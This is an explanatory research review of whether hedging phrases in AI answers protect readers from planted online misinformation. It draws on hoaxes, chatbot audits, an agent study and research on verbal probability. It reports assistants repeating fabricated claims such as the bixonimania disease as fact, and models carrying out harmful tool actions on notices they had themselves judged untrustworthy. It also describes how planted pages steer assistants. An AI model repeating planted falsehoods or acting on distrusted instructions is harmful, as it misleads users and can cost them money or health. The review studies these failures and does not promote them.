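# Do AI hedges protect users from believing planted misinformation?

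## What a hedge is and how its protection can be measured

Planted misinformation is a false claim that someone puts online so that AI systems or readers will pick it up, whether to sell a product, push a story or see what happens. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can repeat these claims because they answer many questions by searching the web and writing a short reply from the results. In one test, a web page by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain ranked its author first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

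When an assistant repeats a planted claim, it sometimes adds a phrase like "this may be satire" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguists call such a phrase a hedge, meaning wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim without denying it. Hedges appeal to developers because the user still gets an answer, along with a warning. It is hard to establish whether readers act on the warning or pass over it and believe the claim.

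### From planted page to answer

An assistant that searches the web turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two of extracted text. The assistant's language model then opens some of the pages or works from the list alone, and condenses what it has into a few sentences. Reasons for doubt can be lost along the way, such as a "satire" notice at the foot of a page or an "about us" link showing that the author sells the product under review.

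Many answers come from search snippets alone. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) questioned GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, about facts that had changed since its training. In 53.6% of the episodes in which Luna searched, it opened no page. In one reply, it agreed that Alex Chriss runs PayPal and cited an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. The figure depends on the set-up. When the researchers gave Luna and six other model configurations the same fixed search results, the share of episodes without an opened page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%, and Luna's fell to 9.9%. Across those runs, answers written from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The study tested outdated facts rather than planted ones, but Walters and colleagues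 warn that misleading text in a snippet could reach an answer in the same way.

Summarising a text can make misinformation harder to detect, even when the summarising model has the full text. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, collected 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which one of the researchers had labelled fake, and had a language model judge each from its transcript. The model mistook one fake video for real when given full transcripts, and 32 when given machine-written summaries. The summaries contained fewer of the speakers' conversational hedges ("maybe", "I wonder"), but also fewer words expressing certainty and emotion, so lost hedges can't be the whole explanation. The full-transcript result also slightly overstates the model's ability, because the model called nearly everything fake, including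 six of the ten real videos. Both the summarising model and the judging model were small by current standards.

Models also don't reliably use what they can work out about a source. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models one untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction or an unsigned rant, surrounded by irrelevant pages. It asked a question that only this document answered and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and decline when unsure. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's answer almost always, though the same models could correctly state which kinds of source deserve more trust. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. This gap matters because an assistant that can rate a source but never acts on the rating will never produce a hedge.

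### Six ways to word one claim

Suppose the maker of an imaginary product, the Brindle kettle, runs a blog called Kettle Notes and announces there that the kettle has won a national safety award. No such award exists. An assistant that retrieves the post could word the claim in any of these ways:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | The Brindle kettle won a national safety award. |
| Attribution | According to Kettle Notes, the Brindle kettle won a national safety award. |
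| Verbal probability | The Brindle kettle probably won a national safety award. |
| First-person doubt | I'm not sure, but I think the Brindle kettle won a national safety award. |
| Source caveat | The Brindle kettle won a national safety award, though the only page reporting this belongs to the kettle's maker. |
| Correction | The Brindle kettle did not win a national safety award. No such award exists. |

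The philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows its content, and that a hedge suspends this signal. On this account, hedges exist to alert the hearer to a risk, and they vary in strength, so "probably" commits a speaker to more than "possibly" does. Some phrases look like hedges but aren't, such as "I learned that the kettle won", which still presents the award as fact.

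Attribution is not always a hedge. Wellner (2023), in *Towards a taxonomy of hedging devices in Standard German*, describes a 1982 classification by the linguist Prince and colleagues, who separated phrases that express the speaker's own doubt ("I think", "probably") from phrases that assign responsibility to a third party ("according to"). Wellner notes that a writer who attributes a claim may have no doubts about it and just be following the rules of citation. An AI answer that names Kettle Notes is ambiguous in the same way, because some readers will take the name as a reason for caution and others will take it as evidence.

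A source caveat removes the ambiguity by giving a reason for doubt that the reader can check. Verbal probabilities and first-person doubt lower the assistant's commitment to the claim without giving a reason. A correction is not a hedge, because it asserts that the claim is false, and the assistant needs grounds for that. There may be no page that denies an obscure planted claim, and in that case a hedge is the strongest wording the assistant can honestly use.

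Many assistants also carry a standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", that is the same for every answer. It applies equally to the Brindle award and to the boiling point of water, so it doesn't help the reader decide which to doubt. Van Elswyk discusses spoken prefaces like "Don't hold me to this", which reduce the speaker's responsibility but leave the claim as strong as before. The standing disclaimer looks closer to those prefaces than to a hedge.

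### Four steps that must all succeed

A hedge can protect a reader only if it appears in the answer and the reader understands it and gives it weight. If the claim matters later, the reader also has to remember the hedge along with the claim.

Experiments tend not to test whether a hedge appears when it is needed, and deployed systems often fail to produce one. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) attributes the problem to language models using the same fluent tone whether or not they can answer a question. In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that compiles long reports from web pages. According to Futurism, the company conceded at launch that the tool struggled to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty.

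A reader understands a hedge when they take it roughly as strongly as the evidence warrants. Readers distinguish strong doubt from weak doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those that opened with "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time.

A reader may understand a hedge and still give it no weight. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Those who saw hedges were asked why the system expressed uncertainty. Of 186 people, 102 attributed it to the system's inability to answer the question, which is a good reason to be careful. A handful thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as legal boilerplate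 has little reason to trust the answer less.

The last step depends on source memory, which is memory of where a claim came from and how it was labelled, not of the claim itself. A shopper looking at the kettle a week later may remember the award but not the blog.

Since each step depends on the one before, the success rates multiply. Suppose an assistant hedges half of the planted claims it repeats, 90% of readers understand the hedge, 60% of those give it weight, and 70% of those still remember it when they need it. The hedge then protects about one reader in five (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19), even though each step succeeds at least half the time. If researchers write the hedge into the answer and question readers immediately, they measure only whether readers understand it and give it weight, so their results will usually overstate the protection in real use.

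### What studies count as protection

Researchers measure protection in several ways. They may ask readers to rate how true a claim is, or record agreement, meaning whether a reader's final answer matches the assistant's. Agreement with a wrong answer is overreliance. They may also track whether readers check the claim by clicking links or searching on their own, or ask whether they would share it, which some people will do with claims they half believe. They may measure belief again days later, or see whether people use the claim when reasoning about something else.

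A hedge can change one of these outcomes without changing the others, or even make one worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which tested finer-grained marks of uncertainty inside AI answers, reports that marks on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) raised agreement with the AI, while marks on the relations between items discouraged outside checking.

Results also depend on how a study records an outcome. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources, and also logged their clicks. Participants reported such reading in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the group, but clicked a link in 31% to 35%. Some may have thought that reading the list of links was enough. One explained that when a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer."

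Memory research shows why later reasoning should be measured separately. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard task, in which participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one withdraws it. When asked to explain what happened, people continue to use the withdrawn cause, sometimes even though they remember that it was withdrawn. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

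Results also depend on when people are tested. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* compared people tested immediately with people tested after a delay. The corrections accounted for about 49% of the relevant variation (partial eta squared) in the immediate group and 7% in the delayed group. The misinformation's own effect was also smaller in the delayed group, at 15% compared with 43%, so some of the drop occurred because there was less left to correct.

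### Protection share

Comparing a hedged claim with an unhedged one shows whether the hedge helps, but testing whether readers would have been better off had the assistant left the claim out requires a third group of comparable people who were never exposed to it. That group's beliefs or answers are the no-exposure baseline. Studies of the continued influence effect have long included such a group, and *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that corrections often fail to reduce reliance on a false claim to this baseline.

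With all three groups, one number expresses how much of the harm the hedge removes:

**protection share = (error with bare claim − error with hedged claim) ÷ (error with bare claim − error with no exposure)**

In an invented example, 60% of people believe that the Brindle kettle won its award after reading the bare claim, and 45% believe it after reading a hedged version. Among people who never saw the claim, 20% guess that it won one. The hedge therefore removes (60 − 45) ÷ (60 − 20), or 37.5%, of the bare claim's effect. That is a little below the 40% to 48% that the estimates of Kim and colleagues imply for wrong medical answers. Belief is still 25 points higher among readers of the hedged version than among people who never saw the claim.

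A share of 100% means that the hedged claim did no more harm than no claim, 0% means that the hedge did nothing, and a negative share means that it backfired. The share is only as accurate as its baseline. If 40% of the unexposed group had believed in the award, the same 15-point gain would give a share of 75%. When the bare claim does little harm, the denominator is so small that a point or two of sampling noise can move the share from 0% to 100%, so the gain in percentage points should be reported next to the share.

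People who get no AI advice often say "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. In the first two studies, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the time, while people who could consult an AI, whose advice was nearly always wrong, declined 6% and 3% of the time. In a later study, where the advice appeared unasked, the rates were 35% without it and 1% with it. An experiment that requires a yes or no answer would miss this difference, because people who don't know would have to guess.

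The baseline of saying nothing also differs between studies. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the AI reported searching the internet for 92.9% of questions, against 19.1% for people who saw unhedged AI answers, so the baseline reflects people's own research. That baseline could be misleading for a planted claim, because the search might turn up the planted page. *Did he or didn't he?*, a set of experiments on how people judge a man called John, used a tighter control. Some participants read that John had an affair, while the comparison group read a neutral sentence instead.

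The protection share also doesn't account for hedges lowering belief in true answers as well as false ones, and an assistant cannot always tell which it is giving. Kim and colleagues attached hedges to both right and wrong answers. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% with an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") and from 92.2% to 89.2% with a first-person hedge. Yet on all the questions the AI answered correctly, the groups that saw hedges on half their answers did no worse overall than the group that saw none, possibly because unhedged answers gain credibility when they appear alongside hedged ones, which would make up the loss.

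If hedges also make users doubt true answers, that limits how freely an assistant should hedge. Suppose a hedge cuts errors by 15 points on false answers, adds 5 points of error on true ones, and both kinds of error matter equally. The hedge then prevents more errors than it causes only on answers with more than a one-in-four chance of being false. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time and hedges everything would prevent 0.75 errors per hundred answers and cause 4.75. On a claim found only on the manufacturer's blog, the same hedge could easily prevent more errors than it causes.

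## What deployed assistants said about planted claims

The evidence on how often assistants hedge the planted claims they repeat comes from two hoaxes and from audits in which researchers presented false claims to many chatbots and categorized their replies.

### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain's web page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied the page almost word for word, both in its own app and in the AI Overviews above Google search results. ChatGPT also repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude didn't. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude recognized the page as false or was just slower to pick it up.

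In his BBC article of 18 February 2026, Germain reports that the chatbots sometimes hedged by noting that the ranking might be a joke. After he edited the page to say "this is not satire", the assistants seemed to take it more seriously for a while. That is one reporter's impression, and chatbots' answers vary from one try to the next, so the change may have been chance. If the edit did cause it, the assistants were judging whether the page was satire partly by its own description of itself, which gives the person who plants a claim some control over the hedge.

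A "might be a joke" caveat also works only if the claim is silly. Germain found AI answers repeating a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and answers about Turkish hair-transplant clinics that came straight from promotional press releases. Nothing about such pages suggests humour, so readers instead need to know that the seller wrote them. Germain argues in the Scientific American interview that this was easier to notice with ordinary search results, because the reader landed on the seller's own site.

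The answers changed after Germain published his story. When Gizmodo asked which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT first offered a list of hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's claim, traced it to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to his blog post. This is a good source caveat because the reader learns how many sources there are and what is wrong with them. But ChatGPT gave it only after a follow-up question, and by then it could draw on news coverage that exposed the hoax.

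Germain had planted a second hoax, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and it still worked after the publicity. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for it while recording an interview with him for Scientific American. The AI Overview presented his invented officers as real, including a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic, and the passages she read out contained no hedge.

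Debunking may have helped the original claim. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, published a rival page that put her first, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain. He suspects that his page had more support online, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false.

### Bixonimania

The other hoax ran for two years and reached the medical literature. In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published blog posts about bixonimania, an eyelid condition they had invented and attributed to blue light from screens. In late April and early May, they posted two preprints (papers put online without peer review) about the condition.

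Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a disease scientists invented as a hoax, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" on 13 April 2024, and on 27 April the search assistant Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026). Gemini attributed the condition to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which cites Nature's April 2026 report on the hoax.

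None of the quoted answers expresses any doubt that bixonimania exists. "Relatively rare" implies that a particular user is less likely to have it, but still presents it as a real disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that chatbots would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies to a user who described pink eyelids, and would bring up bixonimania only once the user had ruled out the alternatives. A reader could reasonably infer from this order that bixonimania was unlikely, but not that it was fictional.

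The preprints contained obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), lists the made-up authors Izgubljenovic, Skanesson, Thurberg and Deep and describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". It names a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation among its funders and sorts patients into skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

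Most of these signs are deep in the text, however. The abstract, the part most likely to appear in a search snippet or be read by someone in a hurry, reads like an ordinary trial report except for the skin types. Copilot answered on 13 April, before either preprint existed, so it can't have overlooked the jokes. Its answer probably relied on the blog posts, but it could still have warned that only a blog mentioned the disease.

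A hedge appeared later, in March 2026, when ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, it described the disease as real, Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The first answer comes close to a correction, but a user who asked on the later day would not have known that anyone had received it. Two answers are far too few to estimate how often the warning appeared, but they show that one good reply to a tester is weak evidence about the reply the next user will get.

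### The paper that cited a fictional disease

The hoax left a written record of people taking up the claim, which is rare in this field. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in India. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the journal Cureus in November 2024. Patients with more severe darkening reported more screen time. In discussing this result, the researchers wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake preprints. The claim supported their finding, which may be why they didn't examine it more closely.

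After Nature asked the journal about the paper, the editor-in-chief retracted it on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and states that the researchers disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April (*Withdrawn*), after it had been online for almost two years.

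Nobody has shown that the three researchers ever saw a hedge, so this is not clearly a case of people ignoring one. They may have found the preprint through an ordinary literature search and read only the abstract. They may also have got the reference from an AI tool, which is how Osmanovic Thunström suspects that many unread references now enter papers. The answers quoted from 2024 suggest that such a tool would have presented the disease as real. Citing a claim in passing is also a weaker commitment than believing it. The episode therefore shows that a planted claim can get past authors and peer reviewers when nothing flags it, but it doesn't show what effect a flag would have had.

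A source caveat can go out of date. In the summer of 2024, an assistant could truthfully have written that only blog posts and unreviewed preprints described bixonimania. That stopped being true in November, when a peer-reviewed journal described it too. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made the models treat the disease as more credible because the journal was peer-reviewed.

In May 2026 a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central's *Bixonimania* points out that this number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people use ChatGPT for health questions each day and is unrelated to the hoax. The headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* claims only that ChatGPT diagnosed "thousands", but that figure has no visible count behind it either. The published evidence is a small number of recorded answers, many of which the team or journalists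 had prompted, and it doesn't support any estimate of how many ordinary users heard of the disease from a chatbot.

### How often audits find a hedge

Unlike the hoaxes, audits have a known total number of answers, which makes it possible to calculate how often assistants repeat a false claim. Most audits record whether an assistant repeated the claim, debunked it or declined to respond, but few count hedges.

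One that does is a 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its testers took 19 false narratives from Russian state-affiliated websites and put each to ten chatbots in three ways. They asked a neutral question, then a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and then made a request in the role of someone who openly wanted disinformation. That came to 570 prompts. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the breakdown:

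| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim as fact | 152 | 27% |
| Repeated the claim with a disclaimer | 29 | 5% |
| Debunked the claim | 245 | 43% |
| Declined to answer | 144 | 25% |

The chatbots repeated a false claim 181 times and hedged 29 of those repeats, or 16%. NewsGuard counted hedged and unhedged repeats alike as failures, which gave its headline rate of 31.75% (181 out of 570). That scoring assumes that disclaimers don't help readers, which the audit couldn't test because it involved no readers. The 16% may also misstate how often ordinary users got a hedge with a false claim, because a third of the prompts came from the would-be propagandist, who would delete any disclaimer.

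The worked example in the previous section assumed that an assistant hedges half of the planted claims it repeats, which left about 19% of readers protected. If the assistant hedges 16% of them instead, and the other steps stay the same, about 6% of readers are protected.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found hedges about as scarce in a different task. They gave eight AI search tools direct excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked them to identify the article, its publisher and its URL. They chose only excerpts for which a normal Google search returned the original in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. ChatGPT got 134 of its 200 wrong and signalled low confidence in 15 answers, so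 it hedged at most 11% of its errors. The review also reported that in an earlier test by the same centre, ChatGPT gave 153 wrong or partly wrong answers and used words such as "appears" or "might" in seven, under 5%.

These tests measured errors the tools made when no one was trying to deceive them, and the researchers ran each query only once. The tests date from late 2024 and February 2025, so they describe much weaker systems than today's. They are relevant because the doubt the tools expressed was a poor guide to their errors. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more questions correctly than the free ones but also got more wrong, because they declined less often. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

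In August 2024, chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's prompts about false claims in the news, and in August 2025 they declined none, according to the NewsGuard text in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of responses containing a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Of the prompts chatbots answered in 2024, about 26% drew a false claim (18 ÷ 69). If the declined prompts were no harder than the others, answering them all would have raised the 2024 rate to about 26%, so roughly half of the increase came from chatbots no longer declining and the rest from worse answers. Perplexity debunked every claim in 2024 but repeated almost half in 2025, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) lists Inflection's chatbot as the worst, at 57%, and Claude as among the best, with no change from 2024.

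Hedging is the obvious compromise for developers who want a chatbot to stop declining to answer without asserting everything it finds. NewsGuard's recent headline figures don't show whether developers chose it, because they count hedged and unhedged repeats together. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the ten false claims that testers put to them, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims in English and Mandarin, and concluded that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to encounter Chinese false claims. Each audit uses different claims, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 rates doesn't reliably show a trend.

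*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit from August 2026, reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arises mainly because the Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so it depends heavily on how refusals are scored. Declining fails to inform people about Taiwan, but it may prevent false beliefs better than repeating a claim with a hedge, since a user who gets no answer stays near the no-exposure baseline unless the question itself contained the claim.

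The other audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that chatbots did well but that the AI summaries above search results did less well. Google's summaries debunked the false narratives most of the time, DuckDuckGo's did so less often, and Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to. The summaries also let false narratives pass unchallenged more often than plain search results did. Microsoft replied that it tells users when they are using AI and encourages them to review the sources, but this disclaimer is the same whether or not a summary debunks the claim. The queries that NPR passed on to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, though other queries may be unaffected, as in Germain's hot dog example.

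None of these audits tested what readers believed after seeing the answers, so they can show that hedges were scarce but not whether the 29 hedged repeats did less harm than the 152 unhedged ones. The closest evidence about readers is more general. Nick Hagar of Northwestern University told CJR (2026) that people who get their news from AI tools know the answers "are not perfect" but use them anyway because they are so convenient. A standing disclaimer tells these people something they already know.

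### When the assistant acts on the claim itself

A hedge can protect users only if they read it in time, and assistants increasingly fill in web forms, send messages, change calendars and make payments without waiting for the user. If an assistant follows a notice's instructions and expresses doubt about the notice only in its closing message, the user may not see the caveat until after the assistant has sent the money.

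Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested this gap with five language models and 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Some notices asked for passwords or payments, and others announced false changes of schedule, place or procedure. Each model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale. Then, in the same conversation, it received simulated tools and a user request to act on the notice. The researchers counted an action as harmful when the model issued a complete command containing the false content.

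All five models acted on notices they had just rated 3 or lower out of 7. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 27% of these notices, and the other four, which are small open-weight models from older generations, acted on between 63% and 99%. Gemini refused every request for credentials or payment but carried out 48% of the false schedule and procedure notices, which it had rated 1.70 on average. It seems to have responded more to the kind of action requested than to its doubts about the notice.

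These numbers are less damning because the models had no way to check a claim about a fictional organisation's timetable, and the user had explicitly told them to act. When users only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%, which suggests that much of the behaviour was obedience to the user. Still, the models acted on more than a quarter of the distrusted notices without any direct instruction. Kanaan and colleagues didn't separate actions that came with a warning from silent ones, so some of the models may have hedged while they complied.

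Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers didn't ask the models to rate a notice's credibility, so an assistant that nobody prompts to consider credibility will probably do worse than these results suggest. Explicit doubt therefore changes behaviour to some extent, but lowering a notice's apparent credibility had little effect. Adding recognisable signs of a scam to the notices cut the models' ratings by almost a full point but harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

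Warning the model about false notices worked better. It cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut the share of genuine requests that Gemini completed from 89% to 48%. The same trade-off applies to hedges in written answers. Kanaan and colleagues propose that developers make a model check or hold back when it is uncertain, before any consequential action. An assistant that stopped to tell the user "only this message mentions the new payment address" would be giving an ordinary source caveat while the user could still act on it.

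## How people read words such as "may" and "probably"

The few hedges on record in answers from deployed AI systems used everyday words. ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably" a made-up label, and the handful of hedged answers in one of the Tow Center's tests contained words like "appears" or "might". How much such a word can protect readers depends partly on how they interpret it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to turn words into percentages.

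### From words to percentages

In a translation task, participants read a hedged sentence and give the percentage they think the speaker has in mind. In a typical example from Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, participants read "It is possible that the battery will last 2 hours" and mark how probable that is on a scale from 0% to 100%.

Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes a much larger version that he ran as an online quiz. More than 5,000 people compared pairs of phrases and then put a percentage on each of 19 phrases, which produced over 150,000 judgments. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread for each phrase from Kucharski's data:

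| Phrase | Median answer | Range covering the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

People agree on words for the middle and ends of the probability scale but disagree on those in between, where most hedges fall. British officials use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to 50%, but the median answer in a quiz was 60%. Some of the disagreement comes from rounding, since more than half of the answers were multiples of ten. The quiz-takers were volunteers, most of them native English speakers and many highly educated, so a general audience might disagree more.

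*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but people differ in what they mean by it. One person may mean a probability of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Users who read "likely" in an assistant's answer will therefore understand it in different ways.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles and found that the average probabilities people assigned to 35 phrases were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the phrases, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain.

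These percentages apply to claims that are either true or false, such as the claim that the Brindle kettle won an award. People read hedges on amounts differently. Juanchich and colleagues showed 50 people charts of how often various results had occurred, such as laptop batteries lasting from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences like "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". About three-quarters chose the highest value on the chart, although it was rare, and most added "up to". A reader told that the kettle "may last 20 years" could likewise take 20 years to be the longest lifespan seen in real tests, even though the maker invented the number.

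### The climate panel's official meanings

Some institutions have tried to give these words fixed numerical meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reserves "very likely" for probabilities of 90% or more and "very unlikely" for 10% or less. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether people read the words that way. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' numbers often didn't match the official ones, and giving them a table of the official meanings helped only slightly. Readers' estimates were too low for words meaning high probabilities and too high for words meaning low ones.

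Readers in other fields also interpret strong words as probabilities closer to 50%. Across the health studies pooled in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, "very likely" averaged 84%, below the IPCC's range. Part of this shift comes from averaging, because a reader who misjudges "very unlikely" can overestimate it by much more than they can underestimate it. In Kucharski's data, the median for "highly unlikely" is 5%, but stray high answers raise the mean to 9%.

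This matters most for strong hedges. If an assistant calls a planted claim "very unlikely", readers will tend to think it more likely than the assistant meant.

Putting the number in the sentence helps readers more than letting them look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the word scale used by US intelligence agencies on 924 people. Some saw the official range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open a table in a new window or hover over the phrase to see the range, and a control group got no guidance. Only the brackets made a substantial difference, raising agreement with the official meaning from 32% to 66%. Explaining an AI assistant's hedges on a help page would therefore probably do little to help users understand them.

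Another approach is to choose words that readers already understand to mean the intended probability. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built a scale for climate reports from how people already understood the phrases, and it conveyed the intended probabilities better than the IPCC's scale. Both remedies require the writer to know the right probability, which an assistant repeating a planted claim may not.

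### Which way a hedge points

Two phrases can suggest the same percentage but draw a listener's attention to different outcomes, a property the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen called directionality. "A chance" and "possible" draw attention to the event happening, while "uncertain" and "unlikely" draw attention to it not happening.

Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, recalls an early demonstration with two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the "not quite certain" forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked who was more right, two-thirds picked the "possible" forecaster, who got credit for pointing in the right direction despite seeming to give the lower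 estimate.

Researchers test whether a phrase draws attention to reasons for or against an event by asking people to continue a sentence after "because". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) used this test in a series of experiments on climate forecasts. In one, 481 UK residents read either that an event was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. They took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, on average 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Nearly half of the "unlikely" group also thought that a scientist who used the word was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% of the other group.

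The climate researchers recommend positive wording such as "a small probability" because they want people to take unlikely dangers seriously. They cite an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". The same evidence favours negative wording for a planted claim. "It is unlikely that the Brindle kettle won a safety award" should lead readers to think of reasons why it didn't, while "there is a small chance that it won" should lead them to think of reasons why it did. Negative wording also gives an impression of disagreement, which is accurate here because the assistant is contradicting the maker's blog.

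The common caveat "this may be satire" is hard to judge. It points readers away from the planted claim by making them think of reasons why the page could be a joke, but at the median reading of 40% for "may", it leaves a 60% chance that the page is serious. "This is probably not real" also points away from the claim and, with "probably" read as about 75%, leaves only a 25% chance that the claim is true. It is the better hedge if the assistant has the evidence to justify it.

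Read literally, "the award may be real" gives the claim only a 40% chance, less than "this may be satire" does. But it directs attention to reasons for believing the claim, while "this may be satire" directs attention to reasons for doubting it. The oil-price result suggests that this direction can matter more than the literal probability when people judge a speaker afterwards. These experiments don't show whether the same is true when people decide what to believe about a past event. The effects varied in the climate research, where "unlikely" greatly lowered the perceived scientific agreement on a forecast of rising temperatures but only slightly lowered it on a forecast of less rain. In a separate experiment, the choice of phrase didn't affect how concerned people felt.

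### Hedges as good manners

People also hedge to be polite or to protect themselves, and readers know this. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews evidence that speakers soften unwelcome news. A doctor may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and "probably" malignant when they are almost certain. Patients often recognise the softening, though some take the words literally and underestimate the danger.

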